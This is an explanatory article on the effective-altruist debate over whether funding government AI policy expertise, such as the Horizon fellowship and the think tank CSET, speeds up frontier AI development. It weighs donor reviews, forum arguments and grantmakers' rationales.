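# Does funding government AI policy expertise speed up frontier AI? The argument in effective altruism

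## What the funding pays for, and what speeding up AI would mean

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use their money and careers to do the most good. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011, and the movement has since become a main source of funding for work on AI risk. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the concern with AI to an institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its staff at first wanted to hasten the arrival of an AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. By 2005 they had concluded that such a system might cause human extinction, and they more or less reversed their aim. EA donors took up the concern in the 2010s as part of existential risk, the risk of extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

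Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest EA-linked funder of AI policy work. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By 2023 it had put about $330 million into reducing AI risk, by Campos and Schiff's count. The field had mostly done technical research before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. A large part of the effort then moved to policy, and Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants there. Much of that money pays for policy capacity, meaning a government's ability to understand AI and act on it through expert staff, outside advice, testing bodies and legal powers.

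Some effective altruists think this spending can backfire by speeding up the arrival of the most capable AI systems, which are the ones they fear. Others reply that no government can slow or steer AI without expert staff, or that the effect on speed is too small to matter. Such doubts are familiar in EA. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation central to the AI-risk community, shut down one of its core programmes because its leaders could not tell whether it had done good or had sped up AI progress. The community uses the term "capabilities externalities" for AI progress that comes as a by-product of other work. Policy grants are harder to judge in this respect than research grants, because nobody at a think tank trains a frontier model and any effect the money has must come through a government.

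### Three ways to buy expertise

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a US nonprofit, funds people through a fellowship. Its founder, Remco Zwetsloot, recounts in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that while recruiting for a Washington think tank in 2019, he noticed that technical experts without policy experience were risky to hire and had almost nowhere to get that experience. He designed the fellowship in response, and Open Philanthropy incubated it. Open Philanthropy (2022) recommended $2,869,940 for that year's cohort, with grants to fellows and to some of their host organisations. Horizon then became a separate nonprofit and spent $2.66 million in its first year.

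Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the process for the 2027 cohort, which takes most of a year. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews and do a short paid work test. Successful applicants train part-time and remotely from January to March, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, and finish with a weekend in Washington. In April and May, fellows choose which offices to approach as possible hosts, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Full-time work usually starts in the summer, with Horizon paying the salary and the host directing the work.

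The base salary is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and $190,000 or more for senior fellows. Benefits, professional development and relocation add up to $23,000, so a mid-level fellow costs around $150,000 a year before Horizon's own overheads. In 2023 the usual base was $105,000, and Zwetsloot said then that he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would never accept a government wage. The senior tier is new and is for people with about twelve years of experience or more. Junior fellows can only go to think tanks, but Horizon expects senior fellows to lead workstreams or advise senior decision-makers, for example. This matters to the argument about acceleration because one person's views can plausibly count for more in those jobs than a junior researcher's.

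Past hosts include the Departments of Commerce and State, the Senate Commerce Committee, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. A notice from Rutgers also lists the White House and the Department of War. An AI expert at DARPA is there to help the government get new technology built, while one on a Senate committee may spend the year drafting limits on it.

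In a job notice from the start of 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and had another 35, its largest cohort, in training and placement for that year. In its call for 2027 fellows that summer, Horizon said it had more than 100 fellows and alumni, and that over 90% of alumni had gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government.

Those figures are impressive for a small programme, but they measure placement and give little evidence of what would have happened without it. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors written when the total was about 50, offers more. Its researchers interviewed several current and former fellows, all of whom felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. Founders Pledge also points out that fewer than 1% of people with new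 AI doctorates go into government, so there are few substitutes for the fellows. Both suggest that Horizon changes who works in these offices. But the interviews are a few self-reports from people the programme had paid, and Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence.

Horizon's donor base has widened since Open Philanthropy's launch grants, or at least become harder to identify. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $7,527,232 received in 2024 through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3,398,603 through Vanguard Charitable. Both organizations manage giving accounts for other people, so these entries do not identify the original donors.

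Horizon takes no policy positions, and its fundraising rules require it to refuse donors who want the fellowship to produce particular policy outcomes. EA's opportunities board lists the programme under AI safety and policy (*2026 Horizon Fellowship*), but Horizon's call for applicants does not mention catastrophic risk and presents the aim as supplying government with people who understand emerging technology. If Horizon keeps strictly to this neutrality, the programme's design does not determine whether it speeds up or slows down AI. That depends on the fellows and their hosts, so a donor who hopes for more caution is betting that well-informed people will tend to advise it.

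Funding for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, pays instead for an institution that employs researchers, publishes analysis and supplies governments with recruits. Zwetsloot helped launch it and ran its research on the AI workforce. He described the guiding question as how to get more of the scientists and engineers "necessary for the U.S. to lead in A.I.", both in general and in government. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding at the time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). That is more than thirty times what the 2022 fellowship cohort cost. Grants on this scale remain unusual, but sums in the low tens of millions do not look exceptional. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*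 (2025) records $11.5 million over two years for a newer think tank that works on AI standards, the governance of compute (the processing power that AI needs) and international agreements.

RAND is an established research body that was advising the US Air Force decades before the term "effective altruism" existed, and it would exist without EA donors. A grant to RAND can pay for more work on AI inside an organisation that officials already consult. It is harder to tell what difference the funding makes at RAND than at CSET, because RAND might have done some of the work on government contracts anyway. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, is now RAND's chief executive, and RAND has hosted Horizon fellows.

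### Working in government on an outside salary

The main legal route for a private body to pay someone who works in a federal agency is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Congress passed it to help state and local governments by lending them federal staff, but federal agencies soon used it mainly to borrow staff themselves. Cui, Ho and colleagues (2024) found in *Governing by Assignment* that by 2022 people on loan under the Act filled nearly one in eight full-time posts at the National Science Foundation.

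*Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (eCFR, 2006) contains the regulations. A nonprofit qualifies to lend staff if one of its principal functions is to offer professional advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities concerned with public management. The agency that wants the person certifies the nonprofit. An assignment can last up to two years and may be extended for two more, and the person must have worked for the lending organisation for at least 90 days beforehand.

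Who pays is negotiable. In its guidance page *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal personnel agency, tells agencies they may cover all, some or none of the cost. Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to the borrowed employee. OPM also tells agencies not to offer these people permanent appointments and not to use the scheme to help anyone change career. That advice is hard to reconcile with a fellowship meant to start careers in public service, at least where a placement relies on the Act.

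CSET supplies a worked case. When Matheny joined the Biden White House in 2021, he used the Act to bring in Ben Buchanan, who directed a CSET project on AI and cybersecurity. Georgetown went on paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university each month. So philanthropy had helped to pay for the institution where he built his expertise, and taxpayers bore the cost of his time in office. (He has said that he followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.)

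The Act covers the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office but not the offices of individual members of Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, which reports complaints of a conflict of interest at Horizon, applies the Act to fellows in Congress. This seems to be a mistake for fellows in members' own offices. House offices take fellows under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), which allows an outside sponsor to pay a fellow if the programme is mainly educational and the office assigns no duties that benefit the sponsor. In the manual's example, a scientist paid by a drug company may work for a committee if she does not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. It is less clear how to apply the test to a sponsor with no product to sell and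 a general interest in AI policy.

### What a government can reach

In this argument, acceleration means that frontier capabilities (what the most advanced AI systems can do) arrive earlier than they would have without a given action. More spending on AI does not count as acceleration if those capabilities arrive no sooner. A policy that only changes the pace of developers well behind the leaders does not count either, unless the leaders react to it.

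Companies need at least five things to push the frontier forward, and governments have some hold on each.

| Input | Government action that could speed AI up | Government action that could slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Faster permits for data centres and power plants; subsidies for chip factories | Limits on chip sales or on the size of training runs |
| Researchers | Easier visas; money for graduate training | Tighter visas; hiring staff away from companies |
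| Algorithms (the methods for training and running models) | Public research grants; open publication | Secrecy rules; cuts to research |
| Capital | Government contracts; tax relief; loan guarantees | Liability rules or taxes that lower expected profit |
| Legal permission | Overriding stricter local laws | Licences, mandatory tests before release, a moratorium |

Governments have the most control over legal permission, since only they can grant or withhold it. They have the next most over compute, because chips and power stations need factories, land and export licences. They probably have the least over algorithms, because ideas are easy to copy and most of the people with useful ones work for private firms. Campos and Schiff make a similar point about the industry generally, arguing that only the largest companies could afford the data, infrastructure and wages behind the leading models,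 which left the initiative with those companies. The same official can often help either to slow AI down or to speed it up, because someone who knows enough about data centres to write a sensible reporting rule also knows enough to advise on how to build them faster.

### From a grant to an earlier date

Nobody has to believe that fellows write code for AI companies in order to think that a fellowship speeds up AI. But the claim does need every link in a chain:

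1. The grant changes who advises the government, or what those advisers know.
2. Their advice changes a policy.
3. The policy changes the supply of an input, such as compute or researchers.
4. The change in that input moves the date at which some frontier capability arrives.

Each link is a comparison with what would have happened anyway. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher called Alice. The effect of funding her is the difference between her results and what the field would have produced without her, which may be close to nothing if ten other teams are working on the same problem. The same applies to placing someone in a congressional office that would otherwise have hired a person with similar views.

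Effective altruists have already had this dispute about a grant with a much more direct link to AI progress. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. The money added directly to capital, one of the five inputs, rather than acting through government, but people who knew the facts well still disagreed about its effect. Critics say it contributed substantially to OpenAI's success and so to faster AI progress. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised the sum slightly earlier or from someone else, and that the grant may have bought some influence over safety.

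A longer chain usually means a smaller expected effect, because the chances multiply. Write *p₁* for the chance that a grant changes who gives the advice, *p₂* for the chance that the advice then changes a policy, *p₃* for the chance that the policy then changes an input, and *d* for the number of days by which the frontier then moves. The expected shift is

*p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × d*.

With invented values of 0.5, 0.05, 0.5 and 60 days for a single fellow, the product is 0.75 days, or 18 hours. If *p₂* is 0.005 instead, which is just as defensible a guess, the product is less than two hours. A hundred fellows at the higher figure would come to 75 days if their effects added up and all went in the same direction. But *d* is negative for a policy that slows AI, so the total for an evenly split cohort could be near zero. Two people can therefore accept the same mechanism and the same list of placements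 and still reach estimates that differ by months.

Arguments on EA forums often run together three questions that need different evidence.

- **Is there any effect on the pace of AI?** One well-documented case, in which a funded person's advice changed a policy and the policy changed an input that was holding developers back, would go a long way towards settling this. A story about how it might happen would not.
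- **How large is it?** This depends on *p₂* and *d* above all, and placement rates carry no information about either. Campos and Schiff compare the field with environmentalism, where campaigners can measure water quality or carbon emissions. Funders of AI-risk work have to rely on indirect indicators.
- **Is it bad on balance?** Someone could grant that a programme brings the frontier forward by a week and still want to fund it, if it also leaves the government with a testing body that can stop a dangerous release. Someone else could think the effect on speed is nil and still prefer to spend the money elsewhere.

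The most common mistake is to treat a plausible way for a grant to speed up AI as enough reason not to make the grant. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A donor who is sure that governments need experts may never ask how those experts affect the pace of AI, though even a valuable programme can speed it up.

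## The case that this funding can speed up AI

The effective altruists who make this case mostly want governments to do more about AI, and several want a halt to its development. They object to the kind of expertise donors have funded. They think the money has gone to people officials find easy to listen to, who may make a government more eager to buy and promote AI without making it better at stopping a dangerous system.

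### Early warnings

The worry predates most of the funding. In 2017 Carrick Flynn, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued on the EA Forum that the basic questions of AI strategy were still too poorly understood for most concrete policy work to go ahead. He advised people who could not help clarify them to build their skills and move towards influential posts in the meantime. The reasoning behind policy fellowships is similar. But until somebody works out which policies reduce the risk, a person in an influential post will work on her office's priorities, which may include advancing AI.

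Michael Dickens (2024) is a private donor with no background in policy. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, he recalls once thinking that policy advocacy might make sense when AI looked closer, but that until then people would think its advocates were crazy. By 2024 he had changed his mind and put an 80% probability on policy being more promising than technical research, though he still warned that bad policy work can backfire.

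By 2022, people who introduced newcomers to AI governance were describing two extremes to avoid, a race in which companies or states cut corners on safety to get ahead of each other, and dominance by a single company or state that makes enormous decisions on everyone's behalf. Government experts could push towards either extreme by planning how to win, or away from it by writing safety tests. Another worry was that people who feared extinction might provoke a backlash if others noticed them backing rules on today's narrow AI systems purely to delay more powerful ones.

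In December 2022 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, published an essay urging people who feared advanced AI to think seriously about slowing it down, an option she thought they had dismissed too quickly. Donors who took that goal seriously could now object to funding a think tank that had no effect on the pace of AI, even if it did no harm. So complaints that policy work was irrelevant began to mix with complaints that it sped AI up, and the two are easy to confuse.

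### Officials who learn how powerful AI is

Suppose an expert convinces a senator that AI could matter as much as nuclear weapons did. This gives her a reason to regulate AI, but also a reason to want plenty of it for her own country. Promoting AI is often easier than regulating it, because it brings factories and jobs, and companies are willing to take part. She votes for quicker permits and bigger research budgets, developers get more compute, and a model that would have finished training in the autumn finishes in the summer.

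Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and its head of policy, shows that one adviser can recommend both building policy capacity and expanding compute. Mikhail Samin, in *Samin's Shortform*, a running page of notes on the EA Forum, attacked Clark for worrying that hasty rules might needlessly slow technical progress. A reader replied with a longer passage from Clark, which listed policies he considered worth having whether powerful AI came soon or late. He wanted outside bodies to test AI systems and governments to monitor AI's economic effects, both of which build policy capacity. He also wanted investment in chip manufacturing and electricity generation, which would expand the supply of compute. Clark expected powerful AI within a few years and took the dangers seriously, so ignorance of the risk cannot explain his list. But he works for a company that needs chips and power,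 so he is a poor guide to what a fellow on a nonprofit's salary would recommend.

Clark saw a related problem in warning officials about specific misuses of AI. He wrote that a vivid demonstration might get their attention but might also inspire somebody to attempt the misuse.

This mechanism is weakest at its first step, where the expert has to change what the official believes. In 2019 a think tank briefing might have been the first serious account of AI that a congressional aide had heard. Since the release of ChatGPT, the same aide has heard about AI's power from newspapers, constituents and the companies themselves, which have an incentive to stress it when they want permits, so one more expert adds little. The argument therefore has more force against the earliest grants, such as Open Philanthropy's money for the Georgetown think tank CSET between 2019 and 2021, than against a fellowship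 that places people now. Dickens offers no evidence about particular officials, which would be needed to show that even the early grants had this effect.

### Military and cyber uses

Some offices that host policy fellows exist to get technology into use. An AI expert at a defence agency may help it choose suppliers, write contracts and find new uses for the software. This work increases demand for AI, and the contracts give developers more capital. Cyber security poses a further problem, according to Dickens, because an AI system that gets better at defending networks may also get better at attacking them.

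It is doubtful that wider use of AI brings frontier capabilities sooner. An army that buys an existing model changes who uses AI, but it speeds up the next model only if its money pays for training that private investors would not have financed. Similarly, specialised security research can adapt a frontier model into a better tool for one agency without teaching the company that built the model anything new. A large defence programme to train new frontier models could more plausibly speed up AI, but a critic would still have to show that the fellow helped bring it about.

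A stronger version of the argument against CSET would start from its research on how the United States could get more AI scientists and engineers. Easier visas for them would directly increase the supply of researchers to frontier companies, so the argument wouldn't depend on military demand. The effect on AI progress would still depend on how many of them would otherwise have worked on AI abroad, and whether frontier companies were short of them.

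### Advisers who avoid talking about extinction

An adviser can also make AI arrive earlier by failing to support a limit that another adviser would have supported. Dickens thinks Open Philanthropy prefers groups that behave respectably and play down extinction, and that it will not pay for work against AI companies. He fears that such groups make it harder for anyone else to talk to officials about extinction, or even help the companies to accelerate. He adds that some of its staff stand to gain if AI companies do well. (This is a reason for suspicion, though it is no evidence about any particular grant.)

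Part of Dickens's argument concerns inside influence, the attempt to change policy through posts and relationships within government. He cites a 1968 article by James C. Thomson on how officials who doubted the Vietnam War kept quiet. They wanted to build up more influence before using it, and they never used it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, says he saw the same thing happen there. A fellow who keeps her fears to herself to win a senior post may still be keeping quiet ten years later, out of habit, when she no longer has a reason to. These cases are anecdotes, and Dickens became less sure of the point after the blogger Scott Alexander replied with examples of insiders who had used their power well.

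Dickens also thinks the caution is unnecessary, citing polling by the AI Policy Institute in which 56% of voters agreed that it would be good to slow AI progress significantly and 27% disagreed. But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models, even though it had well over twice as many supporters as opponents in the institute's polling. Public support was not enough to prevent the veto, which is an argument for having allies inside government as well as outside.

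The effect of this mechanism depends on who would otherwise have had the job. A fellowship reduces the pressure to slow AI if a Senate office hires a fellow who never mentions extinction instead of someone who would have raised it every week, but it changes nothing if the alternative was a young lawyer with no interest in AI. A commenter replying to Samin applies this point to Horizon, arguing that no rival institute that selects people for their concern about extinction could plausibly place as many fellows. That is only the commenter's judgement, but most offices do not have many applicants who want to halt AI.

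The argument is stronger when it is about some groups crowding out others in the debate as a whole. A few well-financed groups with moderate views could come to define what officials regard as the safety position, so that a call for a pause looks extreme even though many voters like the idea. If so, officials who know those groups should take blunter groups less seriously than other officials do. Nobody in the exchange produced evidence of this. Greg Colbourn, a supporter of a moratorium, commented on Dickens's review that effective altruists had tried lobbying behind closed doors and that the AI companies had co-opted it. Dickens agreed that such lobbying had already moved in an unwanted direction. Neither gave an example, and Samin then asked Colbourn for evidence about EA organisations rather than the companies' own lobbyists.

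### Worried people who end up building AI

The best historical evidence that concern about AI can speed it up comes from the founders of leading AI companies. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had founders who worried about existential risk, and Dickens notes that OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly set out to prevent extinction. Yet he thinks OpenAI is probably the worst thing that has ever happened for existential risk. He concludes that he cannot trust people just because they share his fears, since some of them decide that the safest plan is to build the technology first.

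It is a fair lesson about founders. They raised capital, hired researchers and trained frontier models, so they could affect the pace of AI without going through a government. A fellow in a congressional office can't do any of that. To have a similar effect, she would have to join an AI company and make a difference there, or persuade the government to do something on the scale of a new company. Moving to an AI company seems to be rare, since Horizon's own figures show that the great majority of its alumni stay in policy and government, and some of the rest have probably gone to universities or law firms.

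Safety testing could also help developers, though less obviously. A commenter on the essay *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* wondered whether companies might use tests from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, to compare different ingredients in training and keep the ones that score best. The same could happen with a government testing body, which is part of the policy capacity that donors want to build. The commenter also gave the main reason for doubt, which is that companies already run their own tests. A public test could make a capability arrive sooner only if it measured something useful that the companies had not measured themselves.

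### Dickens's review of 28 organisations

In November 2024, Dickens planned to donate $40,000 that year but could not find a grantmaker whose judgement on AI policy suited him. A forum user called Larks had written yearly reviews of AI-safety charities, but the reviews had stopped and had mostly covered technical research. Founders Pledge had current policy recommendations, but Dickens disagreed with several. So he listed all 28 AI policy organisations he could find and spent one to two hours on each.

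He was looking for groups that talk openly about extinction and ask for definite limits on developers. He liked the Center for AI Policy because it had drafted a law. Under the draft, buyers of advanced chips costing about $30,000 would fill in a one-page registration form, developers of the most advanced systems would need permits, and the government could shut down a system that was going out of control. He had little patience with general advice. When the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that advises on extreme risks, urged the British government to ensure that regulators had enough expertise and capacity, he dismissed this as an applause light because nobody thinks regulators should have too little. He is right that almost everyone agrees, but regulators can still lack expertise, and a fellowship provides it by placing an AI expert in a regulator's office.

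Dickens reviewed all six accomplishments of Horizon fellows that the institute highlighted and that looked relevant to AI. He judged them by their effect on existential risk, and the last column below adds a rough assessment of their effect on the pace of AI alone.

| Highlighted work | Dickens's verdict | Plausible effect on the pace of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management standards for NIST, the US standards agency | Perhaps marginally useful | None, or slightly slower if companies have to follow them |
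| An article arguing that people should not worry about existential risk | Likely harmful | Faster, if it weakens support for limits |
| Tools for auditing whether AI is equitable | Irrelevant | None |
| Detecting the fingerprints of AI | Perhaps marginally useful | None |
| Autonomous cyber defence | Likely harmful | Faster, if the methods carry over to frontier models |
| An article on the EU's AI Act | Perhaps marginally useful | Slower, if anyone acts on its hints about slowing AI |

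None of the six looked clearly useful to him. He was 55% confident that the world would be better off without Horizon. Even if he was wrong, he thought the programme had little value, because the fellows seemed to do little work on existential risk. He had no firm opinion on how much credit Horizon deserved for its fellows' work.

His objections to CSET were similar. He counted $105 million that it had received from Open Philanthropy, which he considered reason enough for a small donor to give elsewhere. Most of the publications he looked at had little to do with extinction, and some struck him as too vague to act on. He thought one report, on how the US Department of Defense could use AI to strengthen its military power, was harmful on balance. He wrote that CSET allegedly had considerable political influence, but the clearest result he could find was its collaboration with the Department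 of Defense. He presumed this was bad without knowing the details, because he would prefer the department to be less effective. He acknowledged that CSET might be persuading the department not to build military AI, but said the reports suggested the opposite.

His list of groups he would not fund included Horizon, CSET and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Founders Pledge recommended all three at the time. Two weeks after his review, Open Philanthropy (2024) published its staff's suggestions for individual donors, which included Horizon and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

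### How much the six works can prove

The review is a reasonable way for one donor to choose between charities, and Dickens was open about its limits. It is much weaker as evidence that Horizon speeds up AI.

Six works are a very small sample. Even if they had been drawn at random from everything fellows had done on AI, finding two harmful ones would give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 78% for the true share. Horizon instead chose them to show the public, which favors work that is easy to show, such as papers that think tank fellows publish under their own names. Fellows in Senate offices write memos that nobody outside will read, but their advice has a shorter route to becoming law. The sample therefore tends to miss the placements that matter most to the argument, whichever way they influence policy.

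Dickens mostly complains that the work is irrelevant. Fairness audits do nothing to prevent extinction, but they don't speed up the arrival of new models either. Two of the six works might have sped up AI and two might have slowed it down, all by small and uncertain amounts. Only the cyber project could have added to AI capabilities directly. Dickens writes in a footnote that he sees a good argument that it did net harm, but that there is also an argument the other way.

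His 55% also needs careful reading. It is a view about whether Horizon does more harm than good, and says nothing about how much. Let *h* be the size of the harm if Horizon is harmful and *b* the size of the benefit if it is beneficial. With his credence, the expected value is

*0.45b − 0.55h*,

which is positive whenever *b* is more than about 1.22 times *h*. A donor who agreed with Dickens exactly on the probability could still want Horizon to exist if she thought that a few well-placed fellows might help to pass an important law. Dickens would reply that the fellows rarely work on anything relevant, which makes *b* small. But if they rarely work on anything relevant, *h* should be small too. It is hard to hold both that the programme hardly touches the problem and that it makes the problem much worse.

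His procedure also leaned towards negative verdicts. He stopped looking into an organisation as soon as he found a reason not to donate, so rejected groups had less chance to overcome a bad first impression. He did not send his notes to any of them before publishing. A commenter, Abby Babby, objected that many policy groups have projects they cannot discuss in public, and that a widely read review should go to its subjects for checking. Dickens answered that writing to 28 organisations would take too long, and that talking to people might stop him from saying harsh but true things about them. Larks, drawing on experience with the earlier charity reviews, thought a template and a spreadsheet made the job manageable, and that small groups would often explain in an email what they had never got round to publishing.

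Commenters found at least two errors in Dickens's post. He had missed that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also works with policymakers, and he corrected this after Malo Bourgon, who runs it, pointed it out. He had also written that the Centre for the Governance of AI does far more technical research than policy research. Other readers told him the reverse is true, and he agreed that his description looked wrong. Neither error concerns Horizon or CSET, but both are about what an organisation does rather than how well it does it, which gives some idea of how reliable an hour or two of reading is.

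Dickens answers the point about private work by asking why, if a group's public reports are poor, anyone should expect its private advice to be better. That is a fair reason for a donor to withhold money, but it is less convincing as a description of Washington. A group there may have to keep its public reports bland to have frank conversations, and someone who writes dull papers may be very good at explaining a chip rule to a committee. Outsiders cannot easily tell such a group from one that has nothing to say, so the argument about private work tends to go unresolved.

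### Open Philanthropy's support as a bad sign

Dickens began his search with a rule of thumb against giving to anything that Open Philanthropy had funded. He thought there was an 80% chance that it had bad judgement about AI policy. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, called the rule bizarre, arguing that a funder can make mistakes without being so reliably wrong that its approval counts against a group. Nanda suspected that Dickens saw all AI policy work as a contest between two sides, each undoing the other's efforts. He would have been more sympathetic to the simpler argument that a group Open Philanthropy already supports has less need of anyone else's money.

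Dickens replied that he respected the staff but thought they were making critical mistakes. As far as he could see, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund groups that explicitly put existential risk first or that worked against AI companies, while he wanted to fund groups that did both. He therefore treated Open Philanthropy's support as weak to moderate evidence that a group was following a strategy he did not believe in, though he no longer needed that evidence once he had looked at what the group did. Nanda agreed that this was reasonable given the premises, but disputed some of them.

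Some facts in the same thread count against the premises. Alex Lawsen wrote that he had investigated a grant to Palisade Research, which Open Philanthropy had recently recommended. Palisade builds demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities to show to policymakers, and Dickens had placed it in his top five. In his own review, Dickens also recorded $9 million from Open Philanthropy for the Center for AI Safety, which drafted the first version of SB 1047 and organised a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The money may have been for the centre's research, but a funder determined to keep extinction out of the conversation would be unlikely to choose the centre at all.

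Dickens was less critical of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy than of CSET. The institute had received just under $4 million from Open Philanthropy at the time, and it does policy research, which he generally values less than advocacy. He liked it better than most such groups because its proposals were concrete, and said he might support it if he had a lot more money. His complaint therefore applies only to the EA-funded think tanks whose work he found vague, off the subject or useful to the military.

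### Samin's change of mind and the argument in 2025

Samin defended Horizon under the same review, although he agreed with Dickens about much else. He runs the AI Safety and Governance Fund, a very small group that tests ways of explaining AI risk to the public, which Dickens had just ranked first of the 28. Samin thought Open Philanthropy was making obviously bad decisions and might polarise the issue so much that no meaningful law could pass. But he had given Horizon $2,500 that year because it might place people who care about others where they could do a lot of good. He was not sure it would, and he wished the fellows knew more about existential risk.

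He bet more on the fellows' character than on their opinions about AI. A conscientious official who has never thought about extinction may still take a warning seriously. Whether she does depends on who brings the warning and what else she has to do that week.

By autumn 2025 Samin seems to have lost confidence in this. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, by Eth, Perez and Greenblatt, had recommended donating to Horizon. A past donor to Horizon, almost certainly Samin, replied under the essay that the institute no longer seemed to have a significant impact. The donor wrote that most of its people in government apparently had no time to concentrate on any one issue and did not seem especially worried about existential risk. Samin then made the point about existential risk in a separate post, *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*. "X-risk-pilled" is the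 community's slang for having come to believe that AI could end humanity. He soon added that some readers had told him they had different experiences with a minority of Horizon people.

One reader who replied to the complaint believed that Horizon deliberately mixes people who fear extinction with people who want technology policy to go well, and approved of both. Another made the more serious charge that some fellows were actively working against efforts to reduce existential risk. If documented, this would be the most direct support for the case against Horizon, but a remark in a comment thread does not establish who the fellows were or what they did. A third reader thought that Samin had the wrong test, because Horizon does not claim to select for fear of extinction and it would be dishonest to do so in secret. Donors should ask how closely general expertise in technology policy is connected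 to the outcomes they want, and they could reasonably conclude that the connection is weak or even negative.

Dickens (2025), in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, largely kept to his earlier priorities after writing a longer report on AI policy and advocacy that September. He wanted his donations to make a global ban on developing superintelligent AI more likely. By that standard, nearly any programme that takes no position on policy will look like a poor use of money, whatever its effect on the pace of AI. Ben Landau-Taylor, a former insider now writing for a general magazine, attacked the movement's whole strategy in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*.

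The complaint that fellows lack time also weakens the older argument that they speed AI up. A congressional aide who handles AI along with farming, broadband and constituents' letters is as unlikely to help a frontier developer get a power station as to slow it down. Her salary is therefore a waste to donors who want a ban, but her limited influence is mildly reassuring to anyone who fears acceleration.

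## The case that governments need this expertise to slow or steer AI

The grantmakers who defend this spending mostly accept that nobody yet knows the right policy on AI. They expect governments to face AI decisions that nobody can specify in advance, and they want competent people available when that happens. Dafoe (2020) set out the theory behind this in *AI Governance* while at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He later went to Google DeepMind to direct its work on frontier safety and governance.

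### Paying for people before anyone knows the policy

In Dafoe's two-stage model, early work produces "assets" that later help a general, a chief executive or a head of state make an important decision well. These assets include answers to technical questions, advisers whom the decision-maker already trusts, and networks of people who know whom to call. Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the answers in the papers, because researchers also learn the subject, gain standing and train others.

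On this view, a dull think tank report of the kind Dickens criticized may have been worth funding for what its author learned by writing it. That makes the theory hard to refute, since a donor can excuse any weak publication as training. But Dafoe added in a footnote that answers matter more once a problem becomes clear and needs a written solution. Legislators now write bills about frontier models, so his 80% figure is probably too high for grants made today.

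Dafoe's main example is the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need such control. But no plan from 1913 could have dealt with the espionage, the bargaining between Washington and Moscow or the quirks of the officials involved. The most serious proposal, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, depended on scientists as good as Robert Oppenheimer. He concludes that experts should be ready to adapt what they know and should have the trust of the people making the decisions. But international control failed even with Oppenheimer's involvement, so having such experts guarantees little.

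Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, began *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* with a nuclear case that ended better. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force, and Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it on the fate of the arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect" on him. The two senators introduced a bill later that year, and by 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,616 warheads.

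In this case, a grant led to advice that led to a law, and the law had a measurable result. But Carter himself says the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he briefed them, so the grant made less difference than it first appears.

There was also little doubt in 1991 that fewer loose warheads would be better. Muehlhauser admitted that AI offers few goals that clear. He did not know whether faster AI development would improve the outcome, by making the world richer and its politics easier, or worsen it by leaving less time to prepare. He called this problem "sign uncertainty" and calculated how it could affect a grant. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units on average, or $25,000 per unit. If that 40% is instead split into a 25% chance of 100 units of benefit and a 15% chance of 100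 units of harm, the average falls to 10 units and the cost rises to $100,000 per unit.

He later wrote on the EA Forum that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals with other veterans of the field and found very little agreement, even on whether faster progress raises or lowers the risk. Open Philanthropy therefore put much of its money into research and into people who could act once the goals were clearer. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* gives a similar account of the early years, when the funder saw at least a 10% chance that AI would have effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution by 2036 but few obvious ways to respond.

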